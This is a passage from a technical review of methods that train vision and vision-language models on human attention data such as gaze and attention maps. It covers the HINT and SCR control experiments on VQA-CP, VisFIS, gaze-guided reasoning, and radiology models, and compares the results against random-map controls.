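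Choosing the penalty weight also requires knowing about the shortcut. In the main X-ray experiments, Viviano and colleagues chose the weights using validation data in which the shortcut was already reversed. They repeated the tests with the weight fixed at 1 and validation data that had the same shortcut as the training data. With the view shortcut, ActDiff's AUC was then 0.33, below the 0.37 of ordinary training. With the source shortcut, GradMask still helped, reaching 0.74 against 0.64 for ordinary training. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports the same problem for a different kind of penalty. Tuning on data that matched the training data gave hardly any protection against artificial markers, because it favoured models that used them.

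Ross and colleagues propose a rule that needs no such data: the penalty weight is raised until the penalty is about as large as the task loss. In their tests, a weight that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger weight reduced the network to guessing.

Finally, the shortcut has to occupy a separate part of the input, like a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. The traces a hospital leaves throughout an image don't meet this condition. Some shortcuts have no location. For example, systems that grade spoken English can use the length of an answer as a shortcut. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) points out that a model that processes the raw sound does not receive the length as an input, so a gradient penalty can't be applied to it.

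When a shortcut meets these conditions, remedies simpler than a penalty are often available. One is to train only on shuffled images, which worked best with the source shortcut and has no penalty weight to tune. Another is to balance the training data so that each source has the same number of sick patients. A penalty is the better choice when balanced data are unavailable and the mask is too imprecise to justify removing everything outside it.

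## Testing whether the human data caused the gain

A network that becomes more accurate after training on human maps may have improved for reasons unrelated to what the maps show. Any penalty disturbs training, and this alone can reduce overfitting. The clearest example comes from *visual question answering* (VQA), in which a model answers a written question about an image. Two methods based on human data seemed to make VQA models much more reliable, but other researchers found similar gains when they repeated the methods with the wrong maps.

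### The VQA-CP benchmark

The answers to many questions about images are easy to guess without the image. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, note that about 40 per cent of questions beginning with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". Guessing also works on the test set if its answers are equally lopsided. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, found that a network that received only the question scored 43 per cent on the standard dataset VQA v2, while the best model they tested, which also received the image, scored 60 per cent.

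They built VQA-CP (for "changing priors") so that guessing would fail. They merged the existing training and validation questions and grouped them by their first few words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if the answer to both is "white". They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Although 99 per cent of the words in the test questions also occur in training, the question-only network fell to 16 per cent and the best model to 36.

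### HINT and SCR

Both methods start from UpDn, a 2018 network. An object detector first lists the regions of the image that contain objects and describes each with a vector. UpDn uses the question to give every region an attention weight, then scores each possible answer.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used the VQA-HAT maps of where people sharpened a blurred image, which cover about 6 per cent of the questions. They gave each region a human score based on how much of the map's attention fell inside it rather than outside. The network's own score for region $r$, $\alpha_r$, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's vector. HINT compares the two rankings of the regions and penalises every pair that the network has in the wrong order:

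$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in S}|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

Here $S$ contains the pairs in which people ranked $r$ above $r'$ but the network did the opposite. Suppose people rank a plate above a fork and a fork above a window, and the network scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The network puts the plate 0.4 below the fork and 0.2 below the window, so the penalty is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5 to 46.7 per cent. Applying its ranking loss to the attention weights instead of the gradients had no effect (39.4 per cent). Selvaraju and colleagues argue that later layers can ignore the image even when the attention weights are right. When they removed image regions one at a time, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

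Wu and Mooney's method, *self-critical reasoning* (SCR), also addresses wrong answers. In one of their examples, a man is eating a banana, but the network answers "hot dog" because that answer is more common in training. Training it to depend on the banana may not help if the banana also raises the score of "hot dog". SCR therefore uses two penalties. Let $S(a,v)$ be the sensitivity of answer $a$ to region $v$ (again a sum of gradients), $c$ the correct answer, and $I$ a set of regions that probably matter:

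$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{v_i\in I}\sum_{v_j\notin I}\max\big(0,\;S(c,v_j)-S(c,v_i)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a\in B} w(a)\big(S(a,v^*)-S(c,v^*)\big)$$

The first penalty is zero once some region in $I$ influences the correct answer at least as much as every region outside $I$. The second penalty reduces the influence of $v^*$, the most influential region in $I$, on the wrong answers in $B$, which are up to five answers that the network prefers to the correct one. The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms of the correct answer, so "cattle" hardly counts as a mistake for "cow".

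SCR scored 49.5 per cent on VQA-CP when $I$ came from people's written explanations, 49.2 per cent when it came from the VQA-HAT maps, and 48.5 per cent when Wu and Mooney used the objects named in the question and answer instead. Human explanations therefore accounted for only about one of the ten points SCR gained over UpDn.

### The same gain from wrong maps

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the human data mattered. They took a trained UpDn network, continued its training with HINT or SCR, and averaged the results over five runs. For one control, they inverted the human data by subtracting each region's score from one, so that the network learned to depend on what people had ignored. For two more controls, they gave the regions random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table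 gives accuracy in per cent.

| Continued training | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, test set | VQA-CP, yes/no test questions | VQA v2, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 59.5 |
| HINT, redrawn random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 59.4 |
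| SCR, human explanations | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 61.4 |
| SCR, redrawn random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 61.5 |
| Penalty without maps | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 62.6 |

On the VQA-CP test set, the wrong maps worked as well as the human ones. A network cannot learn to depend on any particular region from scores that change in every pass, yet training with such scores produced the full gain. None of the differences between versions of the same method was statistically significant. Networks trained with human data and those trained with wrong data were also both right or both wrong on 89 to 92 per cent of questions.

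The other columns help explain the gain. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points with HINT and SCR, whereas a network that had learned to use the image better should do well on the training questions too. On VQA v2, where answer frequencies stay the same, every version did worse than UpDn. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported an improvement there, from 62.9 to 63.4 per cent, but they had continued training on all the questions. Shrestha and colleagues used only those with human data, as they had on VQA-CP. The human maps made some difference on VQA v2, where HINT lost 3 points with them and 5 with random maps.

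The last row shows a penalty that uses no maps at all. It trains the network to give every answer a score of zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

$$L = \text{BCE}(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

$p$ contains the network's scores for all answers, $y$ contains the correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual task loss for UpDn. With this penalty applied to only 1 per cent of the training questions, the network reached 48.9 per cent accuracy.

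### Forgetting the answer frequencies

Nearly all the improvement came from yes/no questions. The more common answer to these is "no" in the training set but "yes" in the test set. UpDn had learned to answer "no" so often that it scored 41 per cent on them, worse than random guessing. HINT raised this by 24 points, but raised accuracy by only 2 points on number questions and 0.3 on the rest. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalties made the networks forget the answer frequencies they had learned, which raises accuracy if those frequencies are misleading but otherwise lowers it.

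The penalty without maps shows how this can happen. The gradient of its second term with respect to an answer's raw score equals the answer's current probability. If the network gives "no" a probability of 0.7 and "yes" 0.3, the penalty pushes "no" down more than twice as hard. This shrinks the lead of "no", so weak evidence in the image may be enough for "yes" to win. But a flexible network trained until the loss reached its minimum would only divide every probability by $1+\lambda$, which changes no answers. The effect therefore probably depends on stopping early, and Shrestha and colleagues reported results after only eight passes. The fall in training accuracy is the evidence that HINT and SCR have the same effect with random maps, but the reason they do is less obvious.

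Models gain a lot on VQA-CP from this kind of forgetting. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), by Teney and colleagues, who included all three researchers behind the control experiments, points out that the benchmark's answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training, so a method can do well by avoiding whatever was common in training. One of the paper's baselines ignored the image and drew answers at random, and such simple methods beat the best published results on some types of question. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers had chosen their settings on the test set, which favours settings that suppress answers common in training.

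Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether correct answers depended on the right part of the image. They counted a correct answer as badly grounded if the region that influenced it most was not among the three that people considered most relevant. 70 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 80 per cent of SCR's were badly grounded. Both figures were lower than with wrong maps, so the human data slightly improved the networks' attribution maps. The rank correlation between HINT's attribution maps and human maps was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for UpDn and 0.05 to 0.06 with random maps.

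Using human maps in HINT therefore made the network's explanations somewhat more plausible, but improved its accuracy on VQA-CP no more than random maps did. People may still trust such a network more. When Selvaraju and colleagues showed people attribution maps from two image-captioning networks, 50 per cent of the responses rated the network trained with HINT as more reasonable, and 33 per cent favoured the ordinary one.

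### VisFIS

The failure of HINT and SCR does not mean that no method can learn from such data. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combined the task loss with four other goals:

- The network should answer correctly when it receives only the regions marked as important.
- It should give all answers equal probability when it receives only the unmarked regions.
- Its gradients on unmarked regions should be zero.
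- Its gradients should resemble the human scores.

They also made the test fairer by putting 80 per cent of the examples for each type of question on one side of the shift and 20 per cent on the other, so the test frequencies were not simply the inverse of the training ones. They chose their settings on separate validation data without the shift. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the shifted test sets. All results use UpDn. CLEVR-XAI uses computer-generated scenes, and GQA uses photographs with automatically generated questions.

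| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Also on images with random regions hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR's ranking loss | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS improved accuracy on all three datasets, and also on test questions without a shift, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. This addresses Shrestha and colleagues' objection that real grounding should help with or without a shift. The gain disappeared with random marks, so the content of the marks mattered.

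Random marks are a harsh control, however, because they train the network to answer from regions that may not contain the answer, so beating them does not show that the human data caused the gain. Hiding random regions is a better comparison, and it alone produced a third of the gain on CLEVR-XAI. Only VQA-HAT has real human maps; the marks for CLEVR-XAI and GQA came from the programs that generated the questions. On VQA-HAT, VisFIS was 1.9 points better than the best training without human maps. The benefit was smaller in LXMERT, a more accurate transformer, whose accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test rose from 73.8 to 74.8 per cent.

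VisFIS did not work by making the attribution maps look more human. On CLEVR-XAI, their rank correlation with the marks was 0.23, lower than the 0.29 of ordinary UpDn. Ying and colleagues also examined four million predictions. Among those with the most faithful maps, the network was right about 90 per cent of the time when the map matched the marks perfectly, and about 12.5 per cent of the time when it matched them worst. Among predictions with unfaithful maps, the match was almost unrelated to accuracy. These are correlations, but they suggest that a map that matches the marks is evidence of a correct answer only if it is also faithful.

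### Marks on objects the network cannot see

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, give another reason why the earlier methods failed. UpDn receives the detector's description of each object, not the image. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, a penalty that makes the network depend on that region does not teach it about cows. In their experiments on GQA, the detector correctly described all the necessary objects for only 30 per cent of the training questions. Researchers also usually match marks to regions by location alone, which gave an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, but only 2.6 of them had the right content.

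Reich and Schultz corrected the descriptions in the training data and marked only objects with the right content. They left the test inputs uncorrected, but also scored the networks separately on questions for which the detector had found everything. The table shows each method's gain on shifted test data, in percentage points, over a network trained on the same inputs without that method.

| Method | Usual training, all questions | Usual training, answerable from the input | Corrected training, answerable from the input |
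|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | 0.9 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Training attention weights | −0.9 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| HINT | −1.4 | −1.1 | 1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

With corrected training, all four methods helped, including training attention weights, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found useless. Marks matched by location alone gave gains 0.4 to 2.4 points smaller, so the content of the marks mattered too. These results restore part of the original claim, that training a network to depend on the relevant objects can make it more reliable. But they cover only questions whose objects the detector recognised, about a quarter of the shifted test set, and the training needs exact descriptions of every relevant object. Correcting the inputs without using any of the methods also raised accuracy by 6.6 points, more than the best method added.

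In a second 2024 paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz examined the tests themselves. If a test requires the image, a network should rarely answer correctly without relying on the relevant objects. On GQA-CP-large, a shifted version of GQA, UpDn answered 44.6 per cent of the questions correctly, but two thirds of those correct answers were badly grounded. VQA-CP had the same problem. Whether a network's score improves on such tests is therefore weak evidence about whether its grounding improved.

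Their alternative, GQA-AUG, keeps the question but changes the object. If the answer to a question is "cat", they replace the description of the cat with that of a dog, a bird or another animal, which changes the correct answer. UpDn scored 16 per cent on the edited examples, and badly grounded correct answers made up less than 4 per cent of the total. After training on corrected inputs, it scored 64 per cent, although the answer frequencies in training had not changed. This training used no penalty on attention or gradients, so accurate inputs were enough to teach the network to use the relevant objects.

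### Attention guidance without human labels

Human labels may not be necessary even where guiding attention helps. Le, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Guiding Visual Question Answering with Attention Priors*, learned which words belong to which regions just from the pairing of questions with images. Their system splits a question into noun phrases, such as "the white car", and learns to match the words in each phrase with regions of the right image rather than of other images. The result is a map $\beta^*$ of the regions that the question refers to. They first train the network's attention weights $\beta$ to match this map. They then combine the two whenever the network answers a question:

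$$\beta' = \gamma\beta + (1-\gamma)\beta^*$$

The network learns how large $\gamma$ should be for each question and image. On VQA v2, this raised UpDn's accuracy from 63.3 to 64.3 per cent. Le and colleagues also ran the system with random maps, which gave 63.6 per cent, and with uniform maps, which gave 63.7. So at least 0.6 points of the 1-point gain depended on the content of the maps. Maps from a system trained on human descriptions of image regions gave 64.0, slightly less than the maps learned without labels.

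This supports the idea that better attention can improve accuracy, but not that people have to supply it. It also does not solve the problem HINT and SCR were meant to solve, because accuracy on VQA-CP rose only from 40.6 to 40.8 per cent.

The networks in these experiments date from about 2018 to 2021, and most depend on a separate object detector. Current vision-language models usually process the image directly, so they don't lose objects that a detector leaves out, but they can still guess the answer from the question. The gains may therefore differ in size for these models, but the same controls can be used. Knights, for example, used shuffled maps in the same way with a vision transformer.

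## Guiding the written reasoning of vision-language models with gaze

Many vision-language models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question about an image. This text may not match the image. For example, a model may mention a bar that is not in the chart and then reason correctly from it. *Grounded reasoning* addresses this by having each step cite the place in the image it refers to, usually as a pair of coordinates. Gaze data can therefore also be used to shape the example reasoning that a model learns to imitate, without a penalty on the model's attention weights or gradients.

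### From fixations to reasoning steps

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, tracked the eye movements of 58 people during 7,109 trials. They read charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures, for example to find out which way a certain person was facing. Participants could zoom in and leave markers on objects they had already counted, so they had less to remember.

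Because a list of fixations contains no reasoning, Sarch and colleagues gave the image, the question and the fixation coordinates to an *annotation model*, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which wrote reasoning steps that cite points in the image. They withheld the correct answer so the model had to work it out from the image rather than justify it afterwards. The model wrote 25 versions of the reasoning for each trial, and a filter removed those with wrong answers, repetition or contradictions.

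They then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on examples from 6,411 trials and kept the other 698 for evaluation. The smaller model learned to write this kind of reasoning from only the image and the question.

The conditions differed mainly in how closely the training examples had to follow the fixations. Suppose a person comparing two lines in a chart for 2015 looks at the legend, the blue line, the year on the axis, the legend again, the red line and the year again.

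- *Every fixation* requires six reasoning steps, including two about the legend and two about the year.
- *Selected fixations* allows the annotation model to keep only the legend and the two lines, but not to cite anything else.
- *Gaze as a guide* also allows it to add places without a fixation, such as a value on the vertical axis that the person saw from the corner of their eye. The instructions describe the fixations as a soft hint and tell the annotation model to trust the image if the two disagree. Sarch and colleagues call the resulting model GGR, for Gaze-Guided Reasoner.
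- *Raw gaze* skips the annotation model and uses all the coordinates, with the participant's own spoken comments in between.

In one control, the annotation model had to write a step for every fixation, but the fixations came from other trials. In the other, it wrote grounded reasoning without any fixations.

### Accuracy after fine-tuning

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six benchmarks, two each for charts, counting and search. It also gives agreement with people in bits per fixation, which here measures how much better the cited points predict human fixations than a uniform map does. The human ceiling was 1.97. The last two columns show the same models after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

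| Training examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Bits per fixation | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Bits per fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5 | 0.46 | not given | not given |
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Every fixation, from the wrong trials | 55.8 | 0.01 | not given | not given |
| Raw gaze | 50.2 | 0.96 | 63.3 | 1.02 |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
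| Selected fixations | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Gaze as a guide (GGR) | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

Fine-tuning on examples written with gaze as a guide gave the highest accuracy, but most of the gain came from imitating the reasoning of a much larger model. Examples written without gaze raised accuracy by 8.7 points over the original model, and gaze added another 1.1 points.

Training the model to imitate every fixation barely improved its accuracy over the original model's, and fixations from the wrong trials gave nearly the same accuracy as those from the matching trials. The matching fixations did, however, make the model cite places where people look.

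Sarch and colleagues also ran a wrong-gaze control for GGR, a more important test because GGR is the method they recommend. With fixations from other trials, accuracy was 63.4 per cent, 1.9 points lower than with the correct fixations and 0.8 points lower than with none. The content of the gaze data therefore seems to matter. The wrong fixations reduced accuracy only slightly, probably because the annotation model followed its instructions and relied on the image. The model trained with them scored 0.68 bits for agreement with people, close to the 0.71 of the model trained without gaze.

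These differences are small, and the margins of error of about 0.2 points come from evaluating each trained model three times, so they do not include variation between training runs. The pattern across tasks is more convincing. The gain was largest on visual search, where gaze should help most because knowing where to look in a crowded picture is a large part of the problem. Accuracy with GGR was 3.0 points higher than without gaze on visual search, 0.7 points higher on counting, and 0.5 points lower on charts.

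GGR and selected fixations also differ in how their examples were written. For the selected-fixation and every-fixation examples, the annotation model worked in three stages. It described what was at each fixation, judged its relevance to the question, and then wrote the reasoning. For GGR and the no-gaze control, it wrote the reasoning in one stage. Some of GGR's 2.5-point advantage over selected fixations may come from this difference rather than from the freedom to cite other places. The comparison between selected fixations and every fixation does not have this problem, and selection was 6.9 points better.

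Sarch and colleagues found the same order when they fine-tuned two other models. Gemma 3 4B scored 36.6 per cent with every fixation, 41.4 with selected ones and 43.6 with gaze as a guide. For MiMo-VL-7B, the scores were 55.4, 60.0 and 62.0. These experiments had no control without gaze, so they support using gaze selectively rather than imitating it in full, but they cannot show that gaze was needed.

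### Reinforcement learning without gaze

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Sarch and colleagues trained on about 117,000 further questions about charts, counting and search, without gaze data. The reward depended almost entirely on whether the answer was correct. Five per cent was for the right format, which included citing at least one valid point, but none was for citing the right place.

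After this stage, GGR and the no-gaze model tied at 68.8 per cent. A plausible reason is that the model could now use the rewards to learn where to look, and had far more questions to learn from than the 6,411 gaze trials.

The difference in agreement with people remained. GGR reached 1.15 bits per fixation and the no-gaze model 0.99, so GGR's cited points gave a typical human fixation about 12 per cent more probability. GGR also covered more of what people had looked at, with 60 per cent of human fixations close to one of its points, compared with 52 per cent for the no-gaze model. Its points were also more often close to a human fixation (84 per cent against 80 per cent), so the better coverage wasn't just the result of scattering points more widely.

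Sarch and colleagues also tested whether the cited points were correct. For 1,500 questions, they drew one point at random from each model's reasoning and had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge the point together with the claim it was supposed to support.

| Share of sampled points, in per cent | No gaze | GGR |
|---|---|---|
| On or near the right target, after fine-tuning | 68.3 | 72.7 |
| On or near the right target, after reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 84.1 |
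| Right target and claim supported by the image, after fine-tuning | 58.7 | 63.3 |
| Right target and claim supported by the image, after reinforcement learning | 70.5 | 74.9 |

Gaze improved the placement of points by about 4 percentage points at both stages. Reinforcement learning improved it by more than 11, although the training did not reward correct placement. Two people checked 100 of GPT-6.1 Sol's judgements without knowing which model had produced the text. Each agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol on the placement of 90 points, and they agreed with each other on 92.

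The two models also reasoned differently. The no-gaze model went back to check its results 26 percentage points more often than the original model did, while GGR did so 7 points less often. GGR more often divided the problem into intermediate steps. The no-gaze model tended to answer early and then verify, while GGR tended to explore the image first. Both strategies led to the same accuracy.

Gaze therefore mainly benefits whoever reads the reasoning. A person who checks a cited point will more often find what the text describes, which helps catch mistakes. But the benchmarks are ordinary tests of ability, without cases where a familiar shortcut fails, so equal scores on them don't show whether one model would handle a distribution shift better than the other.

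### Why imitating every fixation hurts

People can keep only a few things in memory at once, so they look back at a chart's legend instead of remembering which color belongs to which line. A vision-language model has the whole image in its input throughout, so it does not need to look again to make up for limited memory. If its training examples include a written step for every glance, it learns to go back over the same places anyway. After reinforcement learning, re-examination was 55 percentage points more common in the every-fixation model's reasoning than in the original model's, and Sarch and colleagues report that it often led to confusion and loops. For GGR, the increase was only 3 points.

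Memory is probably only part of the explanation. The lists from the wrong trials also contained revisits, but to places unrelated to the question, and they gave the same accuracy. Simply having to write about a long list of points may therefore cause much of the harm. Sarch and colleagues also did not remove short fixations or merge neighbouring ones, so the annotation model had to find a reason even for brief early glances like those Müller and colleagues removed from their recordings. Cleaner lists might have made full imitation less harmful.

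The order of fixations is also a doubtful target. Sarch and colleagues split the fixations from each long trial into odd and even ones and tested whether the two halves visited places in the same order. Agreement was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. If half of a person's fixations predict the order of the other half so poorly, there is little fixed sequence for a model to learn.

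The coverage-based gaze loss of Saran and colleagues was an earlier attempt to use gaze selectively in Atari games. In *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games*, Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani (2020) instead trained the network to learn when to use gaze. One part of their system predicts where a player would look, and a gate either passes on or blocks this prediction for each frame.

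In six games, the gate let gaze through on 7 to 37 per cent of frames. In Breakout, where a player hits a ball with a paddle, it opened as the ball came towards the paddle and closed once the ball moved away and no action was needed. The system scored better than a version with a random gate, but the random gate was open about half the time, so the improvement could come from using less gaze rather than from choosing the right moments. A rival method that always used gaze predicted players' actions better in four of the six games, although Thammineni and colleagues report higher game scores for the selective system.

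### Cited points and internal attention

A model can write a pair of coordinates in the same way as any other words, without directing its internal attention to that place or basing its answer on what is there. Sarch and colleagues state that their measure of agreement does not capture internal attention, though they show a few examples in which GGR's attention was concentrated near a point while it wrote that point's coordinates. Even in those cases, the answer may not have depended on what was there.

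Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested two models that reason by zooming in on parts of an image. When they replaced each enlarged region with a wrong one that hardly overlapped it and left the written reasoning as it was, accuracy barely changed. When they kept the regions and put mistakes into the written reasoning, accuracy changed much more. The models relied mostly on their own text and made little use of the enlarged regions.

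Liu and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning reward, which encouraged the models to zoom in whether or not they zoomed in on the right thing. Sarch and colleagues' reward has the same problem, because any valid point satisfies it. Their model may still depend on the places it cites, but showing this would take a similar test, such as moving a point partway through the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

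Liu and colleagues' own remedy, which uses no human data, rewards a model when GPT-4o can answer the question from the enlarged regions alone. It also favors small regions so that the model cannot select the whole image. They report large improvements in how relevant and sufficient the regions were.

*Journey Before Destination* (2025) also found that correct visual steps and correct answers often do not occur together. For example, a model can describe the image accurately and then draw the wrong conclusion. This makes it less surprising that GGR's better points did not produce more correct answers.

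### Reading charts

In *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) tested on charts the older approach, in which gaze trains the attention weights directly. They tracked the gaze of 32 students answering yes/no questions about charts, which gave 4,638 gaze maps for 1,620 charts. They averaged each model's attention to the image over the early layers, all heads and all words of text, and added a squared-error penalty for its distance from the gaze map. The penalty weighted each pixel by $1/(1.1 - G_i)$, where $G_i$ is the human gaze value, so an error at the most-viewed spot counted eleven times as much as the same error where nobody looked.

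The table compares four models that they fine-tuned on the same questions with and without this penalty.

| Model | Accuracy without gaze (%) | Accuracy with gaze (%) | Correlation with gaze maps, without | Correlation with gaze maps, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 62.6 | 63.8 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.9 | 65.5 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.4 | 67.9 | −0.02 | 0.42 |
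| ChartGemma-3B | 72.5 | 72.7 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The attention maps improved greatly in every model, but accuracy rose by at most 2.6 points, and the increase for ChartGemma was not statistically significant. ChartGemma had already learned from more than 120,000 charts, and its result resembles the tie between GGR and the no-gaze model after reinforcement learning. In both cases, gaze made a well-trained model's attention more like people's without making the model more accurate. InternVL2-8B gained more, 3.9 points, when it was trained on only a quarter of the dataset.

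Matching the gaze maps more closely does not always make a model more accurate. Salamatian and colleagues normally spread each fixation over a blob with a width of 40 pixels. When they doubled the width, TinyLLaVA's correlation with the gaze maps rose from 0.39 to 0.49, but its accuracy fell to 61.5 per cent, lower than without any gaze. A blurred map is easier to match, but it marks large parts of the chart as important. Accuracy also depended on the choice of loss, and with three alternatives, including KL divergence, it was no better than without gaze.

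They also tested whether the gaze-trained InternVL2-8B used the regions it attended to. Masking the places where people had looked lowered its accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 5.2 for the model trained without gaze. Both models then scored about 60 per cent, so the advantage of gaze training disappeared. This is better evidence of faithfulness than an attention map that matches human gaze. But masking everything else also lowered the gaze-trained model's accuracy more, by 4.2 points compared with 2.5, so training had not simply shifted its dependence from those other regions to the places where people looked.

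Salamatian and colleagues did not train on gaze maps from other charts, so some of the gain could come from a general habit, such as looking at the plotted data instead of the margins.

### Radiologists' gaze in order

Several medical models from 2026 learn from the order in which radiologists look at an X-ray as well as from the places. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Gaze*, added four special tokens to the start of the answer of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each token stands for one stage of the radiologist's search. In the first part of training, the model learned to predict from each token which image patches the radiologist had viewed at that stage:

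$$L_{\text{gaze}} = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{j=1}^{K_i} -\ln P_i(p_{i,j})$$

Here $p_{i,j}$ is one of the $K_i$ patches viewed at stage $i$, and $P_i$ is the probability the model gives that patch. The sum leaves out stages without gaze data. In the second part, the model learned to report whether each of 14 findings was present. The four tokens contain no written reasoning, so this method lies between training internal weights and training cited steps.

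Li and colleagues ran more controls than most studies of gaze in medicine do. They trained one version on random patches and another on reordered gaze lists, which apparently keeps the viewed places but not their sequence. A third version used gaze as a single heatmap. The table gives the AUC on held-out images from the training dataset, MIMIC-EYE, and percentage accuracy on three X-ray datasets not used in training.

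| Training | MIMIC-EYE (AUC) | CheXpert 5×200 | RSNA | SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 0.876 | 55.6 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Gaze heatmap | 0.875 | 58.4 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Random patches | 0.865 | 56.2 | 69.1 | 60.3 |
| Gaze in shuffled order | 0.885 | 59.3 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Gaze in the original order | 0.902 | 62.5 | 76.6 | 64.1 |

Random patches did not help much on any dataset, so the extra training task alone does not explain the gain. With gaze, accuracy rose by 3 points on MIMIC-EYE and by 4 to 8 points on the other datasets. A model that depended less on the peculiarities of its training data would show this pattern, so the result is some of the better evidence that gaze can make a model more reliable.

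Li and colleagues give no margins of error, and some differences between versions are small. They also did not run a control with gaze from other patients' X-rays, so part of the gain may come from learning that radiologists look mostly at the lungs and heart.

*Seeing through experts' eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combined gaze with radiologists' spoken findings. The dataset, REFLACX, has 3,032 recordings of five radiologists dictating reports while a tracker followed their eyes. For each abnormality a radiologist mentioned, Lee and colleagues clustered the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before the mention. They trained GazeX, a 2-billion-parameter model, to locate the clusters for each finding, describe findings from videos that highlight the clusters in order, and restore the order of shuffled videos.

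After further training, GazeX wrote reports, answered questions and located findings in an image. It answered 65.1 per cent of questions correctly on a large chest X-ray question set, the best result in the comparison. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if any phrase in it matched any phrase in the reference. Some of the other models also had no training on that dataset.

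The positions GazeX gave for findings also agreed better with radiologists' gaze than those of Qwen2-VL, the model it was built on. The correlations were about 0.63 for both coordinates, compared with 0.44 and 0.37 for Qwen2-VL. Lee and colleagues had fine-tuned Qwen2-VL on boxes drawn from the same gaze data, so this comparison measures the value of their additional training tasks, not the value of using gaze. Performance fell when they removed those tasks one at a time, but each task also taught the model about anatomy and the wording of reports. Training a version with gaze from the wrong X-rays would have separated the effect of gaze from the effect of this other knowledge, but they did not do so.

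GazeX missed 27 per cent of the findings that most of the radiologists agreed on, while the average radiologist missed 20 per cent. Lee and colleagues describe these rates as comparable. They propose the model as an assistant that shows which region supports each finding, so that a radiologist can check it, but they have not yet measured whether this reduces missed findings or saves time in practice.

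Other medical models use gaze at different stages. *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) trains a model to predict the features of image regions in the order radiologists viewed them. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) uses gaze only in pretraining, together with clinical information about the patient.

In *MedEyes*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) also call their method gaze-guided, but the gaze is artificial. A medical image model called MedPLIB marks suspicious regions and examines them one at a time, and the program turns this into a search path with reasoning steps. A smaller vision-language model learns from these paths and from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. It averaged 65.9 per cent on five sets of medical questions, compared with 57.4 for the best other medical model.

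Accuracy depended on the quality of the paths. On three of the question sets, it averaged 71.5 per cent with MedPLIB's paths, 61.0 without any and 58.7 with randomly sampled ones. The gain over using no paths is larger than any gain over a no-gaze baseline in the studies with real gaze, but it cannot be credited to human attention, because the paths reflect the medical knowledge of the model that made them. GGR's training examples similarly reflected the reasoning of a larger model.

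## Checking whether the model is more reliable or only looks right

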